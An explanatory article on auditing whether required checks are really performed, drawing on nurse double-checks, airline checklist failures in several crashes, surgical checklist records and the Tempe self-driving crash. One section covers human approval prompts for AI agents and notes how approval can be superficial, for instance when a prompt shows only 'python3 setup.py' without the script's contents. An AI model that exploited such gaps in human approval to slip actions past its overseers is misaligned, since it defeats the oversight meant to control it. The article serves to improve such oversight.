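# Observational audits of whether required checks are actually performed

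## Required checks, signatures and direct observation

In an observational audit of required checks, a trained person watches people at work, in person or on a recording, to find out whether they make the checks their procedures require. The method comes mainly from airline cockpits and hospital wards, but it also fits newer work in which people allow or refuse the actions of artificial intelligence (AI) software. A *required check* is a verification that a written procedure requires a named person to make before work continues. A *sign-off* is the signature, spoken answer or click that records the check as made.

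On a children's ward, a nurse prepares an injection whose dose depends on the child's weight. The hospital requires a second nurse to check it, and both sign the medicine chart. The chart shows that two people signed, but not whether the second nurse recalculated the dose from the child's weight. Her signature would look the same if she had only compared the syringe with the prescription, or had signed at the end of a long shift for a dose she never saw.

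Staff do not always agree on what the second signature is for. Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, compared policy with practice at 16 National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England. At one trust, the second signature was meant to confirm the right patient, the right drug and the correct pump settings, but nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. A nurse who took that view could sign in good faith without checking the patient or the pump settings.

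### Four questions that a sign-off merges

"Was it checked?" sounds like one question, but a check can fail in four ways that have different causes and call for different evidence.

A pilot who hears the name of a switch can answer "set" without looking at it, so a correct response does not show that the check was done. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study of airline crews at work, therefore treats responding without looking as a separate category.

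A check must be done in time to prevent an error. If the second nurse recalculates the dose alone and correctly, but ten minutes after the injection, she could discover an error but not stop it. The time on the record is a poor guide to when the check happened, since staff can sign for it at a different time. England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) found an example in its investigation for *Weight-based medication errors in children*. The hospital's Wi-Fi had dropped out around the time of a dose, the electronic chart had not registered it, and nurses had to sign for it later. Nurses may sign late for a check they did on time, or sign on time before doing any check.

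A second person's check can be independent or primed. In an *independent check*, they reach a result alone, without first being told the first person's result. In a *primed check*, the first person has already shared information that may influence the outcome. *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, gives an example of priming in which a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" Even if the colleague checks carefully and on time, they now know what they are expected to find, so they can make the same mistake as the nurse.

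A check may be performed and still be unable to find an error. A nurse may compare a syringe with the prescription, alone and before the injection, and find that they match even though the prescription is wrong. Comparing them more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because the comparison does not test whether the prescription is correct.

These failures can be distinguished from one another, but they tend to occur together. In the case at the centre of HSIB's investigation, staff made a real effort to get the dose right. Doctors meant to give a four-year-old girl weighing 15.2 kg the blood-thinning drug dalteparin at 100 units per kilogram, which comes to 1,520 units, rounded down to 1,500. The prescribing doctor calculated this correctly, then picked a 15,000-unit syringe from a list for adults on the electronic prescribing system. He meant to edit the dose but did not. A pharmacist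 thought the dose looked high, consulted the standard children's formulary, misread the figure and approved it. Over one weekend the girl received five doses, each ten times the intended amount, and a scan afterwards showed a new bleed in her brain.

Second nurses took part in those administrations, and several queried the dose. One called it "whacking", and some looked it up in the formulary and saw that it was out of range. They were reassured by a free-text note on the system, "as per discussion with haematology", by the pharmacy's approval and, after the first dose, by the fact that colleagues had already given it. The haematologists had discussed the drug, but at a tenth of that dose, in an email exchange that did not include the ward's nurses. The nurse who finally caught the error first noticed an unfamiliar purple banner on the box and connected it with blood in the child's vomit.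 She only then opened the prescription and calculated the dose herself.

HSIB's specialist adviser distinguished checking that a syringe agrees with a prescription from verifying against an outside standard that the prescription is appropriate, a distinction that matters for any audit. The hospital's procedure did not make clear which task the second nurse had to perform, what requirement a successful check would meet, what source the nurse should check against, or how. The adviser also concluded that the checks were not independent, since everyone was relying on the same electronic record. This is a stricter test than whether one nurse told the other the answer, because two people can work separately without speaking and still rely on the same misleading source.

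ISMP explains why this should be expected. Some errors are one person's own mistakes, such as a slip in multiplication, and a second person who repeats the calculation alone will rarely make the same one. Other errors come from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label or an unclear display. The second person sees the same label or display, so even an independent check is less likely to catch these errors. The answer to the fourth question therefore depends on which error the check is meant to find.

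### How three common checks work

Airline crews use *challenge and response*. In the usual arrangement described by the Flight Safety Foundation, one crew member reads a checklist item aloud (the challenge), and another verifies that the action has been carried out or that the control is in the right position (the response). Some airlines make both pilots confirm every item. With a "do list", the crew carry out each item as they hear it. With a "verification list", they set up the aircraft first, then use the list to check their work. The difference matters to an observer because a crew who use a verification list as a do list will touch every switch and say every word, but skip the second check that the procedure was meant to provide.

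The value of a challenge-and-response exchange depends on its order. OGHFA's *Normal Checklists and Crew Coordination*, a briefing note from an aviation guide to human factors, requires the responding pilot to look first, correct anything that is wrong, and then answer. If the pilot cannot achieve the required setting, the answer must be the actual setting. The pilot reading the checklist waits for a definite response, and cross-checks it where required, before moving on. At the end, one pilot calls the checklist complete. Each item therefore involves at least a challenge, a look, an answer and a wait, but an audio recording would capture only the challenge and the answer.

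The usual form on hospital wards is the *two-nurse double-check*. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* distinguishes it from the self-check that all staff should make on their own completed work. In an independent second check, two people separately compare the medicine with the instruction, without knowing each other's result, and both finish before the next stage begins. ISMP's worked example shows how much work this can involve. A pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then returns to the order, recalculates the dose from scratch and compares the result with the syringe.

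Few procedures spell out what an independent double-check involves. Only one of the trusts that Furniss and colleagues visited had a detailed appendix on it. One trust required two people at every stage from the medicine cupboard to the bedside, while others let a single nurse give most infusions and required a second person only for specified high-risk drugs or situations. Some policies included the phrase "where possible". When so much is left to local habit, the check can be reduced to a signature, which is why ISMP warns against letting it become mere "cosigning". In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) watched staff on three English children's wards and found that independent second checks were rare. They think priming developed there as a practical way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must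 "sign for" a medicine. One nurse told them that a colleague shows you the bottle and names the drug and the volume they want, and you say yes or no.

The newest of the three forms is the *approval prompt*. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and an approval prompt is its request for a person to allow or refuse an action it proposes. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*. The person can approve or refuse the action and attach a comment. Many prompts also offer a "don't ask again" option, which approves future actions that nobody has proposed yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that two rival tools, Copilot CLI and Codex, also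 separate one-off approval from a broader permission that lasts for a session or longer.

An approval prompt differs from the older checks in ways that affect all four questions. The person sees the agent's proposal before forming their own view, so the check is closer to a primed one than an independent one. The prompt may also show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the prompt displays only the command. Even someone who reads the whole prompt carefully would have to open the file to check what the script does.

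Reading an agent's finished code is no substitute for checking its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of those actions may never appear in the code. For example, a command can send a file elsewhere without changing the program.

Often nobody is asked to approve an agent's action, because a setting called *auto-approval* lets actions run without asking a person each time. One of Claude Code's modes lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking, for users who prefer to review the changes afterwards. In another, called auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person. Current versions start in auto mode by default in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A missing human check is a failure only if the organisation's own procedure required one for that kind of action.

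### What watching adds to reports and records

In *direct observation*, a trained person watches the work as it happens and records what was done. For example, observers in the airlines' Line Operations Safety Audit sit in the cockpit on normal flights. In *session review*, a trained person codes a recording of the work afterwards, for example by replaying a developer's screen and noting what was open when each approval prompt appeared.

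Unlike the sources that organisations usually rely on, both look at ordinary work, most of which ends well. Accident reports start from an outcome. They can describe one flight or one patient very thoroughly without showing how often other crews do the same thing and land safely. They can also lack the detail that an auditor needs. Dismukes and Berman describe an American study of airline accidents in which the reports did not show whether someone had failed to notice a colleague's error or had noticed it and not spoken up. Incident reports cover milder events, but someone has to recognise that something went wrong and then choose to file a report. If a primed check passes a dose that happens to be correct, nobody has a reason to report it.

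What neither source supplies is a denominator: the number of occasions on which the check was due. Four reports of missed checks in a month could mean four failures in five occasions or four in five thousand. An observer who stays for a whole medication round or a whole flight counts the occasions as well as the failures, so that

rate of missed checks = occasions on which nobody made the check ÷ occasions on which it was due.

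The choice of denominator can change the result a good deal. Suppose 200 doses on a ward were due a second check, and the chart holds second signatures for 190 of them, so documented compliance is 95%. An observer saw a second nurse actually examine the medicine for 160 doses. For 150 of those, the check came before the patient received the dose, and in 30 of the 150 the second nurse worked without hearing the first nurse's answer. Then 80% of the due checks took place, 75% took place in time, and 15% were both timely and independent. Someone who divides the 30 by the 150 timely checks will report 20% instead. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the denominator to compare either with other results. The 95% figure counts signatures, whether or not a check took place. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the subject,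 caution that studies frequently measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check.

Counting what was due takes careful preparation. Furniss and colleagues included both omitted doses and doses that patients received in their main denominator, and where a labelling rule applied to only some infusions, they counted only those. At one trust, the observers learned of a labelling rule only near the end of data collection because it was in a separate policy about a different piece of equipment. Cockpit procedures can include many checks. One airline in Dismukes and Berman's study used 10 checklists containing 197 challenge and response items, and a pilot could depart from the procedure on any item in several ways, such as not answering or not looking.

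The numerator, the number of checks actually performed, is harder still to establish because part of a check takes place in someone's head. Dismukes and Berman used the direction of a pilot's head to judge whether the pilot had looked at an item. They acknowledge that a pilot can face the right panel while looking elsewhere, or look at an instrument without turning to face it. A nurse who recalculates on paper gives an observer more to see than one who does the sum mentally. A developer who pauses for four seconds before clicking "approve" may have understood the command or may have been reading a message on their phone. Before the first observation, somebody therefore has to decide what an auditor must see to conclude that a person really checked.

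## Aviation accidents in which a check was answered but not made

Accident investigators often have evidence that auditors would want. A cockpit voice recorder captures what the pilots said, and a flight data recorder or the wreckage can show where a control was at the time. If a pilot called out one setting while the control was at another, the pilot did not check the setting properly.

In four well-documented airline accidents, the crew took off with a control in the wrong position, although verifying it was on their checklists. At Detroit in 1987, the pilots never ran the checklist. At Madrid in 2008, they skipped an item after an interruption, and one of them later called out the correct flap setting although the flaps were not in that position. At Dallas in 1988, the crew also gave the correct responses for a control that was in the wrong position. On a flight from Cyprus in 2005, the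 crew missed a wrongly set switch in three consecutive checks.

The accidents at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid involved flaps and slats, movable panels on the rear and front edges of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. An airliner that takes off without extending them may leave the ground but struggle to climb. These aircraft therefore had a takeoff warning meant to sound if the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps or slats in the wrong position, but it failed in all three accidents.

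### Detroit, 1987: a checklist nobody started

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 left its gate at Detroit on the evening of 16 August 1987. Flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist. The airline required the first officer to look at the flap handle, the flap indicator and the slat light, then call out the setting, for example "flaps 11". The captain had to look at the indicator and call out the figure he saw. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) that neither pilot made the call because they never ran the checklist. The captain should have asked for it, and the first officer should have prompted him when he did not.

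First officers normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, but at that point this first officer was listening to a recorded airport bulletin. The airport had changed runways, so he had to check in a manual whether the aircraft was light enough for the new one. Meanwhile the captain missed a turn, and a controller gave them another route. The NTSB believed that by the time the crew had dealt with all this, they had reached a point in the taxi when the checklist was usually finished, and they assumed they had done it.

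The taxi checklist was easy to miss in this way because no particular event prompted it. The cabin door closing can remind pilots to run the before-start checklist, and reaching the line where they stop short of the runway can remind them to run the before-takeoff checklist, but they can run the taxi checklist at any time after the aircraft starts to move.

Until eight months before the accident, the before-takeoff checklist also included the flaps. The item was there because pilots at Republic Airlines, which later merged with Northwest, used to taxi with the flaps at 15 degrees and reset them just before takeoff. In May 1985, Republic told crews to set the flaps for takeoff at the start of the taxi instead, and added the item to the taxi checklist. It planned to keep the item on both checklists only temporarily. In December 1986, a revision approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration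 (FAA) removed it from the before-takeoff checklist.

The takeoff warning did not sound because it had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat but could not determine why the breaker had not supplied power. Someone might have pulled it to stop a nuisance alarm, it might have tripped unnoticed, or it might have looked closed without passing current.

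The before-start checklist also included the circuit breakers, and the pilots did answer that item. The first officer began, "Circuit breakers, are ah", the captain replied "Checked" two seconds later, and the first officer moved to the next item one second after that. The NTSB concluded that the inspection of the panels behind the captain could not have been very thorough in that time, though the breaker might also have opened afterwards. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground.

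### Madrid, 2008: an interrupted item and a wrong answer

The crew of Spanair Flight 5022 prepared for takeoff twice on 20 August 2008. On the first attempt they set the flaps correctly, at 11 degrees, and taxied to the runway, but turned back because a temperature probe was overheating. Mechanics disconnected the probe's heater, and the crew started again, now well behind schedule. The data recorder showed the flaps at zero from the start of the second taxi until the crash.

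Spain's civil aviation accident commission, the CIAIAC, identified four missed opportunities in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011). In the first, the crew did not move the flap lever. Company pilots said that the captain usually asked for the flaps and the first officer set them. The operations manual did not describe this routine, and the captain did not ask on the second departure.

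The next opportunity was the after-start checklist, where flaps and slats were the ninth and last item. The pilots should have verified the lever and the lights and answered "set and checked". Just as the first officer reached the item, the captain told him to request permission to taxi, and neither pilot went back to it.

The taxi checklist ended with a takeoff briefing that should have covered the flaps. The first officer read out the item, but the recording contains no audible reply. The CIAIAC thought the captain might have seen no need to repeat the briefing from the first taxi. An earlier item on the list was a light for reserve engine thrust, which comes on only if the slats are in a takeoff position. The light was very probably off, which should have alerted the crew.

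The last opportunity came as the aircraft turned onto the runway. The first officer called out the final items: "eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed". The first "eleven" was the flap value on a panel used to work out the takeoff settings. The second should have been the actual flap position, read from the flap display. The display could have shown 11 degrees only if independent sensors on both wings had made the same error at once. The CIAIAC therefore concluded that the first officer had not really reviewed the instruments. The captain should have been checking the answers, but he was steering onto the runway and had to look outside.

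Answering with a value is usually more informative than answering "set", and human-factors research cited by the CIAIAC recommends it. In this case the first officer had just read the same number from another panel, so he could give the correct value without knowing where the flaps were.

The takeoff warning did not sound, and the CIAIAC could not reliably establish why. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died.

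### Dallas, 1988: two reassuring answers

Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. The CIAIAC cites it as a precedent for the Madrid accident. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that investigators found both the flaps and the lever retracted after the crash. During their checklists, the crew had given the expected answer to two checks that could have revealed the error, saying that the flap lever was in the proper position and that the flap and slat indicators were correct.

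NTSB documents summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) indicated that the pilots of Delta Flight 1141 had chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff, in breach of federal rules. The conversation could well have distracted them, but its length does not establish which check it disrupted. *Delta Air Lines Flight 1141*, an online encyclopaedia article and a weaker source, attributes the silent takeoff warning to an earlier modification of the switch that operated it, made on Boeing's instructions to prevent needless alarms during taxiing.

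### Cyprus to Greece, 2005: one switch and three checks

Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737, took off from Larnaca in Cyprus on 14 August 2005 with its cabin pressure control set to manual instead of automatic. Greece's Air Accident Investigation and Aviation Safety Board reconstructed the flight in *Helios Airways Flight HCY522 Boeing 737-31S at Grammatiko, Hellas* (2006). A ground engineer had tested the cabin for leaks that morning, which required the manual setting. The maintenance instructions required engineers to return the aircraft to its "initial condition" afterwards, but did not list the pressure control switch as something to reset.

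The pilots should have corrected the setting during their preflight procedure, and could have caught it in the checklists before engine start and after takeoff. A memory chip in the pressure controller showed the switch stayed on manual. A green light marked "MANUAL" would have been on throughout, but green did not signal a fault on this panel.

The wording of the pre-start checklist made the error easier to miss. One item covered both air conditioning and pressurisation, and the final word of its required answer, "set", stood for eight actions on the pressurisation panel. Many pilots told the AAIASB informally that when they gave this answer, they had checked only that the cruise and landing altitudes were correct. A pilot who did that could answer in good faith without looking at the mode switch.

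Nobody knows what the Helios pilots said, because no voice recording of the departure survives. There is no sign that they were interrupted before takeoff. The AAIASB pointed to habit and time pressure, and noted that the after-takeoff checklist comes when pilots are also raising the landing gear, watching the climb and talking to controllers. The three checks gave less protection than three independent checks would have, because the same two people looked at the same panel each time and had good reason to expect the switch to be on automatic, as it nearly always was.

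A warning did sound this time, at about 12,000 feet, but the aircraft used the same horn for low cabin pressure and a wrong takeoff setting. The AAIASB concluded from the crew's actions that they mistook the horn for a takeoff warning. The captain radioed the company for help, and the ground engineer asked him to confirm that the pressure control was on automatic, but the setting did not change. The pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on under automatic control until it ran out of fuel. All 121 people on board died.

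### What accident reports cannot show

Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, considered 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, or about 19%, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and did not catch the omission with the associated checklist. This is strong evidence that the problem matters, but the 19% is a share of accidents attributed to crews rather than of all flights, so it does not measure how often checklists fail.

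The accidents at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid show only some of the missed checks, because in each case the takeoff warning failed too. When the warning works, the pilots can abandon the takeoff, set the flaps and leave a few minutes late. The CIAIAC describes a case from a NASA database of safety reports in which both defences failed but the crew recovered. In May 2005, a Boeing 737 took off from Washington's Reagan National Airport without takeoff flaps, and a tripped circuit breaker had disabled the warning. At 100 feet the control column began to shake, a sign of an approaching stall. The first officer noticed the problem and moved the flap lever, and the crew regained control.

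Accident totals are a poor measure of how reliably crews perform checks. Suppose that crews reach the runway with the flaps unset on one flight in 10,000, that the warning independently fails on one flight in 1,000, and that every takeoff with both failures ends in a crash. That gives one crash in 10 million flights. The crash rate is the same if crews miss the flaps ten times as often but the warning fails a tenth as often. An airline with a dependable alarm could therefore have a serious and growing problem with its checklists that doesn't show up in the accident statistics.

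Investigators of a single accident usually have only one flight to work with, so it is hard for them to tell how common a crew's habits are. They can occasionally recover a crew's earlier habits from recorded data, as they did after a Gulfstream accident in 2014. In the Northwest accident at Detroit, neither pilot seemed uncomfortable with the other's loose use of checklists, and colleagues had described their work as standard, meticulous and professional. The NTSB inferred that both pilots were used to working this way and that other crew members they had flown with accepted it. But it could not conclude that a significant number of Northwest crews did the same, and it had no direct evidence of an industry-wide problem. FAA inspectors had carried out 1,493 operations inspections on Northwest's DC-9 fleet between October 1986 and August 1987.

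Even for that flight, the voice recording preserves the answer but not where the pilot looked. The CIAIAC could tell that "eleven" was wrong because the data recorder and the physical evidence contradicted it. Had the flaps been at 11 degrees, the first officer could have said the same word without looking, and the recording would have sounded like a good check. Accident investigations therefore tend to uncover an unmade check when the item was wrong, and they miss the much more common case in which the pilot does not look but the item is set correctly.

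Investigators also cannot rely on witnesses to establish how an aircraft was configured. At Detroit, two Northwest first officers in nearby aircraft recalled seeing Flight 255 with its flaps extended, and one of them testified that the slats were out too. The NTSB found that the flaps and slats were retracted.

Training and check pilots had recorded that the Helios first officer made mistakes and omissions in using checklists. After the Dallas crash, inspectors found significant "lapses" in Delta crews' cockpit procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit ‘Lapses’*. At Spanair, by contrast, the CIAIAC reviewed 75 official inspections from the year before the accident and found that none noted weaknesses in how crews worked together. It counted this in the airline's favour but gave it limited weight, because pilots pay special attention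 to procedures when they know an inspector is examining them.

### What an observer should watch for

The accidents suggest several things to record on an ordinary flight, most of which have equivalents in other kinds of work:

- Whether anyone starts the checklist. An observer who waits for the first item to come up will not notice a list that nobody began, so they need to know beforehand when each one is due and who should call for it.
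- Where an interruption falls. The observer should write down the last item completed and whether the crew return to the next one. Items at the end of a list need particular attention, since a crew can easily take an almost finished checklist for a finished one.
- The actual position of the control when the pilot answers. The observer should read it from the instrument, without relying on the spoken value. This is the only item here that would directly expose a correct answer about a wrong setting.
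- Answers that arrive too early. The Spanair captain gave some before-start answers before the first officer had read the items, and the CIAIAC thought it unlikely that the first officer could have checked them.
- Answers that arrive too late or come from the wrong person. At Detroit, the first officer read the last three before-start items, answered them himself and announced that the checklist was complete. The captain, whose job it was to answer, said "On, on, on" three seconds later.
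- The time available for looking. Two seconds may be enough to read one dial, but not to inspect two panels of circuit breakers.
- What the second person is doing. If the procedure relies on the captain to confirm an answer, the observer should note whether the captain is free to look at the instrument or is busy steering the aircraft.
- How much a single word covers. Where "set" stands for eight actions, the observer should record which of the eight the pilot visibly checked.
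- Anything that has changed since the last normal departure. Maintenance can leave a switch in an unusual position, and a return to the gate can leave a crew remembering checks from the first attempt. The observer should note whether they repeat those checks or carry on from memory.

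## Choosing between signatures, recordings and an observer

An auditor can look for evidence of a required check in signed records, the staff's own accounts, data that equipment stores automatically, or video, or can send someone to watch. These methods differ greatly in cost. A hospital already holds a signed record for every operation, but it has to pay an observer by the hour. The methods also differ in what they can capture, since a signed form doesn't show whether the checklist was interrupted or an answer was given too early.

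### Signed records

The surgical safety checklist is a good test of signed records because researchers have compared the paperwork with the operations themselves. The World Health Organization introduced the checklist in 2008. Staff stop to confirm items aloud before the anaesthetic (the "sign-in"), before the first incision (the "time-out") and before the patient leaves the room (the "sign-out").

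In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at a children's hospital. According to the hospital's own data, staff completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time, but the observed teams performed an average of 4 of its 13 items, and no team performed all of them.

A record already at 100% cannot show an improvement. Levy also contributed to a follow-up by Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014), *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*. According to a summary by ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, a children's hospital raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years.

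In Copenhagen, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video and sound from 45 gynaecological operations with the electronic records of the same operations. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks on a computer screen. The records put average completion at 89%, and the video put it at 47%. The gap varied a good deal from item to item:

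| Checklist item | Completed on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Site of the operation, at sign-in | 21 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Team introductions | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Position of the patient | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |

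The records could understate the checks as well as overstate them. In six operations, staff confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in but nobody ticked the item, so a missing tick does not prove that a check was missed.

The 47% also needs careful reading, because the researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud during the right phase. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but they almost never announced it, so those checks were recorded as missed. They also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. The video therefore shows that staff left out about half of the spoken confirmations that the checklist requires at set times, not that they skipped half of the safety work. The nurse ticked most of the omitted confirmations anyway.

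The electronic record could not have revealed the early sponge counts, because it does not show when staff completed each item. It also does not show who was listening, whereas the video showed that about a third of the people present at sign-out were busy with something else.

Even so, the pattern of ticks can hint at how staff filled in the checklist. In 31 of the operations, nearly every sign-in item had a tick, while in the other 14, most of the items that concern the anaesthetic team were blank. The nurse ticked "risk of blood loss" in all 31 of the first group and none of the second, although staff mentioned it aloud in only two of the 45 operations. This looks more like ticking in blocks than ticking each item as the team confirmed it. An auditor can search for such patterns cheaply before paying anyone to watch.

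Medication records have similar weaknesses. Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared three ways of finding errors in the same 2,556 doses at 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities: watching staff give the medicine, reviewing charts and reading incident reports. A pharmacist confirmed 457 errors. Observers found 300 of them, missing about a third, while chart reviewers found 17 and the incident reports contained one. Observation cost $4.82 per dose and chart review only $0.63, but chart reviewers found so few errors that each one cost about $95 to detect, compared with about $41 for observation. The study counted errors in doses rather than missed checks, so the exact ratios may not apply to audits of checks.

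### What staff report

Asking staff is also cheap and can reach many workplaces at once. In *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022) used self-reported data from 15 hospital sites, each covering at least 200 operations, on whether staff had applied each of the checklist's three sections.

People can truthfully answer yes to such a broad question after doing very little of the check. In Copenhagen, the answer for both the sign-in and the time-out would have been yes in all 45 operations, although teams completed only 40% of the sign-in items and 47% of the time-out items on average. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist; Systematic Review*, which covers 13 studies of compliance, similarly reports that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases, but that the share observers saw them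 complete varied widely.

Managers' accounts can be just as unreliable. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated that its use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues therefore had trained team members watch 854 operations at ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015). As their title suggests, practice fell short of what the hospitals had reported.

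Interviews are still the best way to learn why people do what they do. A recording would not have revealed the misunderstanding about second signatures that Furniss and colleagues found at one English trust. An auditor should ask staff what they think a check is for, but should not rely on their estimates of how often they do it.

### Automatic data and the Bedford accident

Some checks involve movements that a machine already records. After starting the engines of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet, a pilot must move the control surfaces (the elevators, ailerons and rudder) as far as they will go in each direction. If the crew have forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds these surfaces still while the aircraft is parked, the controls will not move freely.

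On the night of 31 May 2014, the crew of a G-IV at Bedford, Massachusetts, left the gust lock on, did not do the control check and tried to take off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire. All seven people on board died.

A recorder on the aircraft held data from 176 takeoffs over nine months, including the last one, all by the same two pilots. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) counted 2 complete control checks and 16 partial ones. The pilots had not made a complete check before 173 of the previous 175 takeoffs, or more than 98%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) listed the checks by takeoff number. The pilots made at least a partial check before 8 of the first 14 takeoffs, and 2 of those 8 checks were complete. They made only partial checks after that, before 10 of the remaining 162 takeoffs.

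Other evidence about these pilots was much more reassuring. Their company's manual required them to complete all checklists, and the company had passed outside safety audits in 2010 and 2012. But the 2012 auditor did not watch a flight, because none was scheduled during the audit, and relied on the pilots' annual simulator tests to verify that they used checklists properly. One of the two pilots was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures.

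A contract pilot told investigators that the captain had made a complete control check before each of their flights together. That may well have been true. They had flown together only two or three times, several years earlier, and a pilot may be more careful with an unfamiliar colleague. The NTSB thought that even an auditor on board might not have seen how far the crew normally departed from procedure. The recorder ran on ordinary flights, but the company had no programme for examining its data.

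The NTSB had no figures on how common the omission was elsewhere, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 22,458 flights (15.62%) and no valid check before 2,923 (2.03%). In total, 25,381 flights (17.66%) did not comply.

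With so many flights, the study could also look for changes over time. The share of flights with no valid check averaged 2.80% before the Bedford accident and 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report. The share with a partial check did not differ significantly between the two periods. The accident may have led some crews to stop skipping the check, but it seems to have had little effect on crews who did only part of it.

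These figures depend on the minimum deflection a surface had to reach in both directions to count as checked. The analysts calculated it from rigging tolerances and sensor accuracy. A crew that stopped just short on one surface would fall into the same "partial" group as a crew that checked only the rudder. The sample was also unusual, since only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a flight-data monitoring programme. Operators who choose to monitor their flights may be more careful than others, in which case the true rate of skipped or partial checks across business aviation would be higher.

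The data also did not show why pilots omitted the checks. Operators had supplied the data anonymously, which, as Flying magazine pointed out, limited deeper analysis of causes. At Bedford, investigators knew who the pilots were but could not interview them because both had died. The NTSB inferred from the consistent pattern that the omission was intentional and habitual, but acknowledged that it had little hard evidence about the pilots' reasons.

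The control check suits a recorder unusually well because so much of it is physical. But the data can show only that the rudder moved, not whether the pilot noticed which way it moved and that this was correct. A pilot who reads a flap gauge, or a nurse who compares a syringe with a prescription, may leave no trace. Similarly, an AI agent's approval log can record a click without showing whether the person read the command.

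### Video and the Tempe crash

Video can show some of what a recorder misses, including where people look, but only if somebody reviews it. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) analysed footage from a camera inside the car that faced the operator. During the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads before the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive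 operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber could have looked for this behaviour earlier, because it had installed inward-facing cameras in its test cars. The company told investigators that managers spot-checked the footage at random, but that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

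In the reviews that did take place between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. But the company kept records only of reviews that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how often reviews found one.

Waiting for reports was a particularly poor way to choose footage in this case, because the colleague best placed to report an operator for using a phone was no longer in the car. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash, a change the NTSB criticised for removing a layer of safety.

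The footage showed where the operator was looking but not what she was looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of view. Investigators needed electronic records to establish why she was looking there. She told them that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

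When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car again and installed cameras that monitored the driver's attention in real time. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Supervisors therefore did not have to search through hours of uneventful driving.

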